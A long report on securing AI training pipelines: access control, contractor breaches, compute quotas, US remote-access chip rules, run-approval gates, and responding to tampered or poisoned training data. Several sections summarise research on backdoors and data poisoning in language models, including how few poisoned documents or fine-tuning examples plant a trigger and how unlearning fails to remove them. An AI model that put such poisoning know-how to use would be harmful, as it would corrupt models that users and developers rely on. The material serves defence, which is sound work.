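Anyone who steals a password gains all of its owner's access rights. Multifactor login also requires another proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. RAND recommends it for all access to cloud data and for entry to critical areas of a building, where it protects against copied badges. An attacker can still use a convincing fake login page to collect a password and code, then enter both on the real site within seconds. A hardware security key resists this attack because its response is valid only for the real site's address, so the laboratory gives one to everyone who can change or approve data.

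Because programs cannot enter a code from a phone, they identify themselves with access keys. Developers sometimes leave these keys in scripts, where anyone who can read the scripts can copy them. RAND recommends storing the keys in a secret manager, a service that encrypts them and supplies them only to approved programs.

The laboratory logs when people read documents as well as when they change them, because a log of changes alone would not show copying. It also limits how much each person can read. A limit of 10,000 licensed articles a day is plenty for inspection, but at that rate copying all 20 million would take about five and a half years. The training job has to read everything, so it has a separate identity that no person can log in with.

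People also keep access they no longer need unless someone removes it. If the staffing firm replaces two writers a month and nobody closes the old accounts, 12 former writers will still be able to log in after six months. Each writer's account therefore expires at the end of the month unless the firm confirms that the person still works on the project. For its own staff, the laboratory compares accounts with the payroll every week and asks each team leader every quarter which access rights people still use.

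### Contractors and labelling firms

Checking the quality of a supplier's work does not show how well the supplier protects it. The example laboratory shares instructions, sample questions and sometimes early model answers with its staffing firm, and a competitor could learn a lot from these.

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material. Some were marked confidential, and some were editable. An outsider who changed an instruction could have influenced every label workers produced from it without touching the dataset, though there is no report that anyone did.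 Labelling instructions therefore need the same approval and signatures as the data.

Contractors may also see more than their task requires. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) describes reports that people reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbot could see users' personal data, including selfies. The reviewers had permission to open the conversations. Meta said it had safeguards. A laboratory can reduce such exposure by masking personal details before it sends material to reviewers, and by giving each reviewer only the part of a conversation needed for the task.

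A more serious breach affected Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used package that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code was designed to collect login credentials, and that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information about its experts. Reports that the intruder also obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote.

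Nolan reported that developers removed the malicious code within hours of its discovery, but the intruder had access to Mercor's systems for several days. Mercor has not explained exactly how the intruder moved through them. In general, deleting a malicious package does not cancel the credentials it has already stolen, so an affected company has to replace every credential the package could have read.

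Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but the notice with its findings is dated 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's last recorded access. A careful investigation can take that long, while the laboratory's training run takes less than three days. The laboratory's contract should therefore require the staffing firm to report a suspected breach within a day or two, even if it does not yet know what the intruder took. The data engineers can then hold back recent deliveries and compare earlier ones with the signed copies.

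The laboratory also reduces what a breach at the staffing firm could expose. Each writer has a personal account and cannot see other writers' work. The firm receives no copy of the model, and it deletes its copies of finished examples 30 days after the laboratory accepts them.

### Quotas, budgets and expiring credentials

A quota limits how much computing power a person or project can use at once, while a budget limits the total over a longer period. Both control costs and limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. RAND lists hijacked compute among the threats to AI infrastructure.

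Each researcher at the laboratory may use one eight-processor server for tests. The full run has its own budget of 4,700 processor-hours, about 15% more than the expected 4,100. If the run reaches that limit, the software saves the model, so that a budgeting mistake doesn't lose work, and pauses the run. A researcher has to explain the overrun before the run continues.

Expiring credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A key stolen at a random point in its life will work, on average, for half of that life, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and six hours for a 12-hour key. With a 12-hour login and an eight-processor quota, a thief could use at most 96 processor-hours, worth about $290 at $3 an hour. Unlimited use of the whole cluster for a week would be worth about $32,000.

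A 12-hour credential would expire before the 64-hour training run finished. The training job therefore has its own credential, which the key service renews every hour while the job is on the approved list. Removing the job from the list cuts off its access within an hour. Short-lived credentials don't help much if an intruder still controls the machine, because the intruder can take each new credential as it arrives.

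### Noticing stolen processor time

On an account where users can create new servers, stolen processor time usually appears on the bill. The laboratory should set an alert for sudden rises in spending and forbid new servers in regions it never uses. However, it rents whole training servers at a fixed price, whether they are busy or idle, so a spending alert would not detect someone mining cryptocurrency on them at night.

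Infrastructure engineers compare two records. The job scheduler lists who used which processors and for how long, while the processor drivers report how busy each processor was. If the scheduler shows 6,000 processor-hours in a week and the drivers show 6,900, the engineers have to explain the other 900. They also look for use at odd hours, jobs with no named owner and connections to unfamiliar addresses.

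Training speed during the full run can also help reveal a hidden program. The cluster should take about 1.3 seconds per batch. If a hidden program took a tenth of the cluster's capacity, each batch would take about 1.44 seconds and the run would finish seven hours late. The run would still use only about 4,560 processor-hours, so the budget limit would not stop it. A failing network card or an overheated chip can also slow training, and the engineers should investigate the slowdown in either case.

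These checks do little against data theft because copying the 14-gigabyte model takes almost no processor time. The laboratory has to rely on its network records and reading limits to detect the copying.

### Lost research time and authorised insiders

Suppose each of the three researchers makes five requests a week that need someone else's approval, and each request interrupts the researcher's work for 15 minutes. The approver spends ten minutes on each. Together, the researchers and the approver lose a little over six hours a week, equivalent to about 5% of the researchers' working time. If the whole cluster stood idle for two hours while a researcher waited for approval, the wasted processor time would cost $384. On a cluster of 4,096 processors, the same wait would waste about $25,000.

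The laboratory can avoid most of these delays by matching the control to the possible harm. Researchers may run small tests on approved data without asking anyone. One person can pause a run, because someone who notices a problem at night should not have to wake a colleague first. Resuming the run with different settings or data takes two people. Having two approvers, either of whom can approve a request, also reduces delays. If each is away on 10% of working days, and their absences are unrelated, both will be away on only 1%.

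Access controls are weakest against people who misuse access they need for their work. For example, a researcher allowed to read licensed articles can photograph the screen, and a writer whose job is to submit examples can submit poisoned ones. Two-person approval does not help if both people take part in the misuse or the second does not understand what they are approving.

Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that a senior employee downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other internal files to a personal online drive while in contact with Mercor. The allegation is not proof, but an insider could commit such a theft without a break-in and while staying far below a limit of 10,000 documents a day. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would make it harder, and a log of who opened which file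 would help investigators afterwards.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

The laboratory's own controls don't cover its cloud provider's other customers. One of them might use rented processors to attack other companies, or to train a model on chips that the customer's government could not buy. Some US officials and legislators therefore want cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do.

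In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring US companies that rent out servers and storage to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The companies would also have to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

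The department argued that attackers rent US servers under temporary accounts, carry out an attack and quickly move to other servers. Resellers may not record who their customers are, so investigators may have nobody to question. Verifying customers' identities would make it harder for the same person to keep returning under new names.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The latest status on Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers*, dates from 29 April 2024, when the public consultation closed and the department began processing the responses. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the original basis for the AI training reporting requirement.

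### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for years its export rules did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

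The rule covers data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Anyone who knowingly exports advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. A data centre that begins serving these customers later, using chips it already has, also needs one. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

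The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for a single chip is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. If the example laboratory's 64 processors were H100s, they would reach about 8% of it.

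At the speed assumed for its processors, 760 chips could complete the laboratory's training run in about five and a half hours, but would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, and it covers customers far too small to train a leading model. But a higher threshold would make it easier for a large customer to divide its work among several data centres. The rule deals with this partly by adding together the capacity of data centres that share workloads.

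An exporter has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. Earlier in 2026, a rule in the Federal Register made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users.

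WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has legal authority for every part of the new rule. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not itself an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. The rule also applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a foreign customer rents them.

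### Bills before Congress

The bill the bureau supported, the Remote Access Security Act, would let it control a foreign person's use of restricted technology over a network (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The choice of chips, countries and customers would be left to later regulations. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) stated that the bureau had no authority under current law to require a licence for such access. The November rule depends on the bureau having some such authority, so the bill could settle the dispute.

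A narrower proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting costs providers less than mandatory checks, but a provider that makes money from a suspicious customer has little reason to report them.

| Measure | Main requirement or power | Status in early December 2026 |
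|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | US cloud companies verify foreign customers | No final rule reported |
| November 2026 rule | Licences and ownership checks for data centres abroad | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Authority to control remote access | Passed the House in January 2026, not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud companies | Introduced in June 2026, no reported passage |

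The Remote Access Security Act could still pass as part of a larger bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that there was pressure in Congress to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress does not pass the Act before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief supporting the bill, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt cloud companies, which for nearly twenty years have designed their compliance procedures on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

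### The case against customer checks

The most serious objection to these checks is that customers can evade them. A criminal can use a stolen identity, and a company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. When the Department of Commerce first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents said that capable attackers would avoid the checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the aim of the January 2024 proposal but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

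US authorities are investigating possible export violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in 2025. Checking only Megaspeed's name would not have revealed who was using the chips. That is a good argument for asking about owners and end users, as the November rule does, but investigators then depend on answers that an intermediary may have reason to falsify.

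Identity checks also create a privacy risk. Providers commonly ask for an email address and a payment method. If they also have to collect identity documents, they will hold valuable personal data, and the Mercor breach shows that an intruder may download such data. A provider could keep only a note that the customer passed, but investigators would have less information. Respondents in 2021 also asked the department to make any rule compatible with European and Californian privacy law.

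Most of those who commented on costs expected them to be substantial, and some warned that US restrictions would drive customers to foreign providers. Fixed costs burden small companies most. In its response to the later proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition says most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. The department proposed to consider a provider's size and risk, and to exempt providers that follow approved practices for preventing abuse.

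Small customers could bear some of the cost too. A $20 check adds less than 0.2% to the laboratory's $12,000 computing bill but 40% to the bill of a student who rents $50 of processor time. Requiring detailed checks only above a certain amount of computing makes sense for model training, because a student with $50 cannot train a dangerous model from scratch. But a threshold that exempts the student would also exempt many of the attackers that the January 2024 proposal was meant to identify, because a cyberattack may need only one cheap server.

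## Approving a training run and responding to a failed check

The example laboratory's access rules stop anyone from starting the full training run alone, but they do not ensure that the cluster reads the dataset the security officer signed or that its servers are the ones the infrastructure engineers checked. Before the run starts, someone has to confirm that it will use the approved data on the approved machines, and decide what to do if anything differs.

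### What the approval covers

The laboratory approves a training run by signing a file that lists the root hash of the dataset, the hash of the software image, the eight servers, the training settings and an expiry date. The training program compares these values with what it finds on the cluster and starts only if they all match. A looser approval, such as "the October run", would still apply if a researcher changed the mixture of sources or the provider replaced a server.

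Matching can also reveal problems that separate checks miss. Even if the licensed articles are fit for training and a cluster abroad is secure, the archive's contract may forbid copying the articles to that country.

NIST's guidance on secure AI development, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gives attestations of a dataset's integrity and provenance as examples of the evidence that development tools should produce. The laboratory's approver reads such evidence instead of relying on colleagues' assurances:

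| Evidence | Who supplies it | What the approver looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset roots | Data engineers | Two valid signatures, and the same hashes on the cluster |
| Source ratings and licences | Security officer and lawyer | A rating for every source, and a list of data with unknown origins |
| Screening results | Data engineers | The share of harmless test documents that the filters caught |
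| Server reports | Key service | Successful attestation of all eight servers |
| Package scan | Infrastructure engineers | A date within the past few days and no serious flaws |
| Code and settings | Researchers | The reviewed version, the data mixture, the random seeds and the budget |
| Recovery plan | Researchers | How often the run saves the model, and who can pause it |

The research director gives the final approval but also wants the model finished on time. For software designs, Booth and colleagues recommend automated checks and a reviewer who took no part in the design. The same arrangement suits a training run, so the security officer can refuse approval, and the director cannot overrule a refusal based on a stop rule. If the director approved the data while the officer was away, the run waits for the officer to return so that one person does not approve both the data and the run.

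### Which failures stop a run

Tan and colleagues propose an automated gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each component and records why. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate holds the model until the team converts it to a safer format or supplies proof of its origin. The laboratory likewise treats a missing result as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could get past a scanner by crashing it.

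| Failure | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset's hash or signature does not match | Stop | Nobody knows what the model would learn from |
| A server fails attestation | Stop until the provider replaces it | Its software could alter the data or copy the weights |
| The training network can reach the internet | Stop | An intruder could send the weights out |
| The log store receives no entries | Stop | Nobody could investigate the run afterwards |
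| Some web pages name no author | Accept | The record still gives each page's address and collection date |
| The provider's outside audit is two months overdue | Accept for one run | The laboratory's own tests cover the most serious risks |

A failed check has to stop the run if the laboratory could not undo the resulting harm or tell whether any had occurred. When someone accepts a failure, the officer records that person's name, the reason and the date the exception ends. If the same exception comes up in several runs, the laboratory should fix the problem or change the rule.

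Booth and colleagues suggest considering human approval for checks that exceed a risk threshold. Software can then handle the small exceptions, leaving the approver time to read the serious ones.

### When a database fails its certificate check

In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies recommended verifying a training database's certificate when a run accesses the database. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

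The cause may be trivial, such as an expired certificate. Stopping is still right, because the certificate authority may instead have revoked the certificate because someone stole its key, and the engineers cannot tell which happened until they investigate. They then hash the text again and compare the log with the hashes held by outsiders.

NSA is less strict about individual files at download, where it tells developers only to discard any that fail a hash check. This difference is reasonable because web pages often change for legitimate reasons, while the laboratory's stored files should not change. Stopping before a run is also fairly cheap, since leaving the laboratory's 64 processors idle costs $192 an hour.

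### Changes between the check and the run

A check at 8 a.m. shows only what the files contained at that time. The training program reads them over the next 64 hours, so an intruder could alter a document after the check but before the program reads it. Even a short gap matters, because a partly trained model can learn a simple backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches.

The laboratory closes this gap by training from a fixed, signed snapshot:

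1. Engineers copy the approved dataset to storage that refuses changes and deletions until the run ends.
2. Software converts the text to tokens. Two people sign the root hash of the token files as well, because the model learns from these files and not from the original text.
3. The training program requests each file by its hash. A name such as "latest" could point to a different file tomorrow.
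4. The program hashes each file again after loading it into memory, and pauses the run if the hash differs.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) used a similar lock for experiments on removing data from models. The software hashed each file of the prepared data and stopped if a locked version had changed. X notes that this does not stop a malicious operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. The laboratory therefore keeps the signed root in the key service, where the people who run the storage cannot replace it.

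A snapshot also preserves mistakes. If someone finds a bad document ten hours into the run, the engineers have to pause the run, make a new snapshot and obtain a new approval to remove it.

### Case 1: 40,000 files fail on the morning of the run

Suppose the engineers copy the dataset from a cleaning server to the cluster overnight. At 8 a.m. the check finds that 40,000 document files, stored in 31 of the corpus's 1,400 larger files, do not match their signed hashes, so the run does not start.

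The engineers first verify the signature on the list of hashes and compare the list with an outside auditor's copy, because a damaged list would make unchanged files fail the check. The list is sound, so they look for what changed the files.

| Possible cause | Typical signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Unreadable or shortened text, failures on one drive, disk errors in the log | A backup copy matches the signed hash |
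| Innocent update | The same kind of change in every file, made by a known script | Running the script on the approved files produces the same new hashes |
| Tampering | A few changes in meaning, often on one subject, with no matching job in the log | Neither of the other tests explains the change |

Software runs the first two tests on all 40,000 files. It finds that 31,400 were on a failing drive, and their backups match the signed hashes. Another 8,560 are newer versions produced by the script that removes email addresses. A colleague had updated the script after the approval, and the copying program had taken the newest version of each file.

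That leaves 40 web pages about one blood-pressure medicine, each with a dose that was changed after the screening step that compares doses between sites. The engineers treat the changes as tampering until someone proves otherwise. If they had read a random sample of 100 failed files, they would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 40, and would probably have blamed the drive for all the failures.

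They then quarantine the 40 pages, the failing drive and a copy of the server's logs. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data when a dataset first arrives, but Booth and colleagues note that reviewing data afterwards can help identify a problem's root cause. The laboratory keeps the evidence in a restricted folder that no training job can read.

The approver now has to weigh delay against starting without the files:

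| Option | Delay | Cost of idle processors | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all the files as they are | None | $0 | The false doses enter the model |
| Leave out all 40,000 | 1 hour | $192 | The intruder may still have access |
| Restore 39,960 and leave out 40 | 3 hours | $576 | The intruder may still have access |
| Find out how the intruder got in first | About 24 hours | $4,608 | Earlier changes may be hard to find |

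Leaving out the files would hardly matter, since their 40,000 documents make up about 0.03% of the corpus, but training on them unexamined would be reckless because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a simple backdoor. The 40 altered pages are probably too few to create a backdoor, but the intruder may also have changed documents before the officer signed the dataset, and the hash check cannot detect those changes.

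The officer therefore chooses the longest delay. If a poisoned model could cost the laboratory's customers $2 million, spending $4,608 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than about 0.23 percentage points. The logs show that someone edited the pages during a repair session on the cleaning server, using an infrastructure engineer's laptop that turns out to contain malware. The officer cancels the engineer's credentials and checks what else that session touched. The data engineers then rebuild the affected files from the raw data, compare them with the signed versions, and make a new snapshot without the 40 pages. Two people sign the snapshot, and the run starts the next morning under a new approval.

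If the repair session had left no log, a day's investigation might have been inconclusive. The laboratory would then have had to choose between extending the delay and rebuilding everything the server had handled.

### Case 2: a bad source discovered after training

Suppose the archive reports a break-in three months after the run. An intruder had been able to alter one publisher's articles before delivery 3, which contained 12,000 of them. A comparison with the publisher's own copies shows that 1,500 articles were changed. Each pairs an unusual phrase with false advice about storing pesticides.

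The data engineers search the provenance records for the publisher, then for every dataset that contains its articles. Each approval names a dataset's root hash and each model's bill of materials names the approval, so the search leads from the articles to the models:

| What the search finds | Why it is affected |
|---|---|
| The training set and its tokenised copy | They contain the altered articles |
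| The 7-billion-parameter model | It trained on them |
| A small trial model | It trained on a sample of the same set |
| The chat model | It started from the affected weights |
| 3,000 practice questions | The chat model wrote them |
| A quality filter | It learned from the licensed articles what good text looks like |

The chat model belongs on the list even though its own fine-tuning data was clean, because a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning. The engineers also contact anyone outside the laboratory who has downloaded the weights.

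Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. The laboratory withdraws the chat model and restores the previous one, after checking that it did not use delivery 3. It then has four possible remedies, with very different computing bills:

| Remedy | Approximate computing bill | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from random weights | $12,000 | A list of all the poisoned data |
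| Restarting from an earlier copy | Nearly $12,000 | A copy saved before the first poisoned article |
| 1,700 more batches of clean text | $120 | Clean data |
| Unlearning, with the method described below | $26 | A trigger that the engineers plant themselves |

### Retraining when some of the poison is still unknown

Researchers judge the other remedies against retraining, but any poison left in the data will put the trigger into the new model too, as Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024). In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulation affected 1% of the training data, and retraining did not remove its effects even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples. If the laboratory found only 80% of its 1,500 altered articles, 300 would remain, which could still be enough for a simple backdoor.

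The laboratory should therefore remove all 12,000 of the publisher's articles. The extra 10,500 are less than 0.01% of the corpus, so keeping them is not worth the risk of missing an altered one. The engineers also compare the rest of delivery 3 with other publishers' copies, in case the break-in was more extensive than the archive estimated.

### Restarting from an earlier copy

When poisoned records are scattered through the training data, few saved copies of the model are usable. X calculates that if *m* bad records are at random positions in the training order, the expected share of the run to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), even if a copy was saved just before the first one. That share is 50% for one record, 95.2% for 20 and over 99.9% for the laboratory's 1,500 articles.

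In one of X's experiments, the software removed a random 5% of the records from the training of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The result matched a reference run without those records bit for bit, but the removal took 3,136 seconds, nearly as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original training. In another run, where the unwanted records were all near the end, the software had to repeat only 40.8% of the steps. Exact repetition also requires a log of the data order, random seeds and learning rates, and X tested it only on single processors. A clean saved copy and a record of the data order would be enough for the laboratory, because it does not need an identical model.

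The method is much more useful for poison in fine-tuning data, because the laboratory would have to repeat only a short round of training. A developer could train on its riskiest sources last for this reason, but little training would then follow to weaken anything the model learned from them.

### Further clean training

The NSA's advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data applies only during training, not to a finished model. Experiments that trained poisoned models further on clean data have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues planted three language-switching backdoors using different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and the backdoors weakened at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early drop does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

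The type of training matters too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning examples that teach models to refuse harmful requests. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated it. The same type of training did not remove Hu and colleagues' pre-training backdoor, possibly because the clean preference data in the first experiment dealt with harmful requests, as the backdoor did. The laboratory could not count on its own preference data covering the same subject as a backdoor.

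### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Researchers developed much of it for privacy, where the aim is often to stop a model from repeating particular text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning," describes poisoned data as a harder test because a model can stop repeating the poisoned documents and still respond to their trigger.

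In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) gave existing unlearning methods a list containing only poisoned examples and tested whether the poison's effects disappeared. The methods often failed across several types of attack and model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining.

Gradient ascent, a common method, can replace one wrong answer with another. It raises the model's error on the poisoned examples, whereas ordinary training would lower it. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "Sports". Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Sports", but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the others rise. The trigger may now produce "Business" for an article about a war, an error that a test counting only "Sports" answers would not detect.

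*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) instead trains a classifier to give the same answer with and without the suspected trigger. On models with 66 million to about 7 billion parameters, this method beat the strongest competing method in 30 of 45 settings. But in one setting, a treated model classified only 46.8% of triggered texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for a retrained model. The method also has to estimate the trigger from examples that a detector has flagged, so it can inherit the detector's mistakes.

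Other results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a simple kind of backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data, a case where retraining would probably have failed. *BackFlush* reports that planting a harmless backdoor and then removing it can also erase existing ones, although the version that used gradient ascent made the model less useful.

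Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far this effect spreads. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors in each. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on that backdoor's trigger followed by ordinary text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. The same number of steps on clean text alone had no effect, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

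Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when both removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. All their triggers were strings of three unusual words, so some of the suppression may have come from the models learning to ignore such strings. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase might not be suppressed.

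In the experiment, planting a backdoor took 50 steps and removing it took 20, and the two together used about 294 million tokens. That is 0.2% of the laboratory's run, which gives the $26 in the table. The laboratory knows the phrase in the altered articles, so it could train the model to unlearn that phrase and test the result, but it could not test for a second trigger it had missed. Because retraining would cost only $12,000, the laboratory should retrain. A developer whose retraining would cost $210 million has a stronger reason to try unlearning first, while blocking the known phrase and leaving the source out of its next model's training data.

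### Data added later for fine-tuning

The approval for pre-training does not cover data added later. NSA recommends cleaning training data before every process that adjusts a model's weights, and Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever a developer retrains it or adds a new data source. Even a small amount of new data can introduce a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) made a backdoor work on more than 90% of triggered prompts.

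When new examples arrive, the laboratory repeats these checks:

- The officer rates the source and its supplier, even if the laboratory has used that supplier before.
- The engineers screen the new examples alone and then together with the existing ones, because some poison has an effect only in a mixture.
- They search for overlap with the tests they will use to grade the model.
- They confirm the hash of the starting weights, and check whether anyone has reported a problem with the data behind them.
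- The infrastructure engineers scan the software image again and repeat the attestation of the servers.

The old training data does not need another full screening if its root hash still matches and nobody has reported a problem with its sources. The model needs new tests after each round, though. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became visible only after fine-tuning had taught the model the format for issuing commands, so a test of the pre-trained weights would have missed it. Ordinary questions rarely set off a backdoor, so the laboratory's tests should also include every suspicious phrase from its screening and supplier reports.

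## What standards and laws require, and how to assess compliance

The example laboratory wrote its own rules for approving a training run, so a customer who wants to rely on its model needs an outside standard to judge those rules against. Most published guidance on securing training data and machines is voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but its security duties cover only some AI systems. Buyers can fill part of the gap through contracts that make following voluntary guidance a condition of the purchase.

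### Four sets of guidance

The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* with partners including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of its ten practices are specific enough for an outsider to check, including AES-256 encryption, storage devices that meet the US cryptographic standard FIPS 140-3, and secure erasure of drives before reuse.

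Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A, the NIST guidance on secure AI development, for companies that develop models, companies that build products on them, and buyers. Its practice PW.3 concerns confirming the integrity of data before use and has three tasks:

- Analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and reduce the risks as necessary (high priority).
- Track the provenance of the data where it is known, and document which data has no known provenance (medium priority).
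- Include adversarial samples, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail, in the training and testing data (medium priority).

A developer that knew the origin of none of its data could complete the provenance task just by recording that. Booth and colleagues also separate recommendations from points to consider. They recommend verifying the data's integrity before use, but only suggest considering whether a person should examine the data. An assessor who treated both as requirements would fail developers for omitting something optional.

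*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first bears directly on training data and machines. The draft is at an early stage. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed it as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November.

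RAND ranks the controls in each phase of its lists by how much risk they could reduce, using weighted threats from two published catalogues. This helps a small laboratory decide what to do first. RAND offers the order only as a starting point, since an organisation may face different threats or already have some of the controls.

| Guidance | Intended readers | Legal force | What it covers at these two stages |
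|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, by NSA and partners | Mainly organisations that use AI | Voluntary | Reliable sources, signed data, a provenance ledger, screening, encryption, trusted computing environments |
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Model developers, product builders and buyers | Voluntary outside the US government | Data checks before use, separate environments, least privilege, continuous monitoring |
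| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | Organisations managing cybersecurity risks from AI | Voluntary, preliminary draft | Securing AI system components, within a general security programme |
| Control lists, by RAND | Organisations that build or run AI systems | None | Ranked controls for data, algorithms, compute and staff |

For the example laboratory, SP 800-218A is the best starting point because it was written for developers. The joint guidance gives more detail on data, and RAND's lists give more on machines. None of them is a pass-or-fail test. Booth and colleagues say SP 800-218A is not a checklist, and they expect each organisation to leave out tasks that don't apply. But they ask the organisation to document any parts of a model that its secure development practices don't cover, which gives an assessor a list of known gaps.

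### NIST's unfinished control overlays

NIST also keeps a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. A control overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including one for developers.

On 29 September 2026, an executive order told US departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the project on 20 October, and its page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Earlier documents keep their old titles, so searches need both terms. Despite the new name, one of the overlays covers ordinary predictive software, such as programs that screen job applicants.

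In early December 2026, the page still offered only the concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The outline (NIST, 2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June, and scheduled the whole series to be finished in 2027 if resources allowed. The developer overlay is still a proposal. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would link controls in the catalogue to the practices in SP 800-218A and in a separate draft about the misuse of powerful models.

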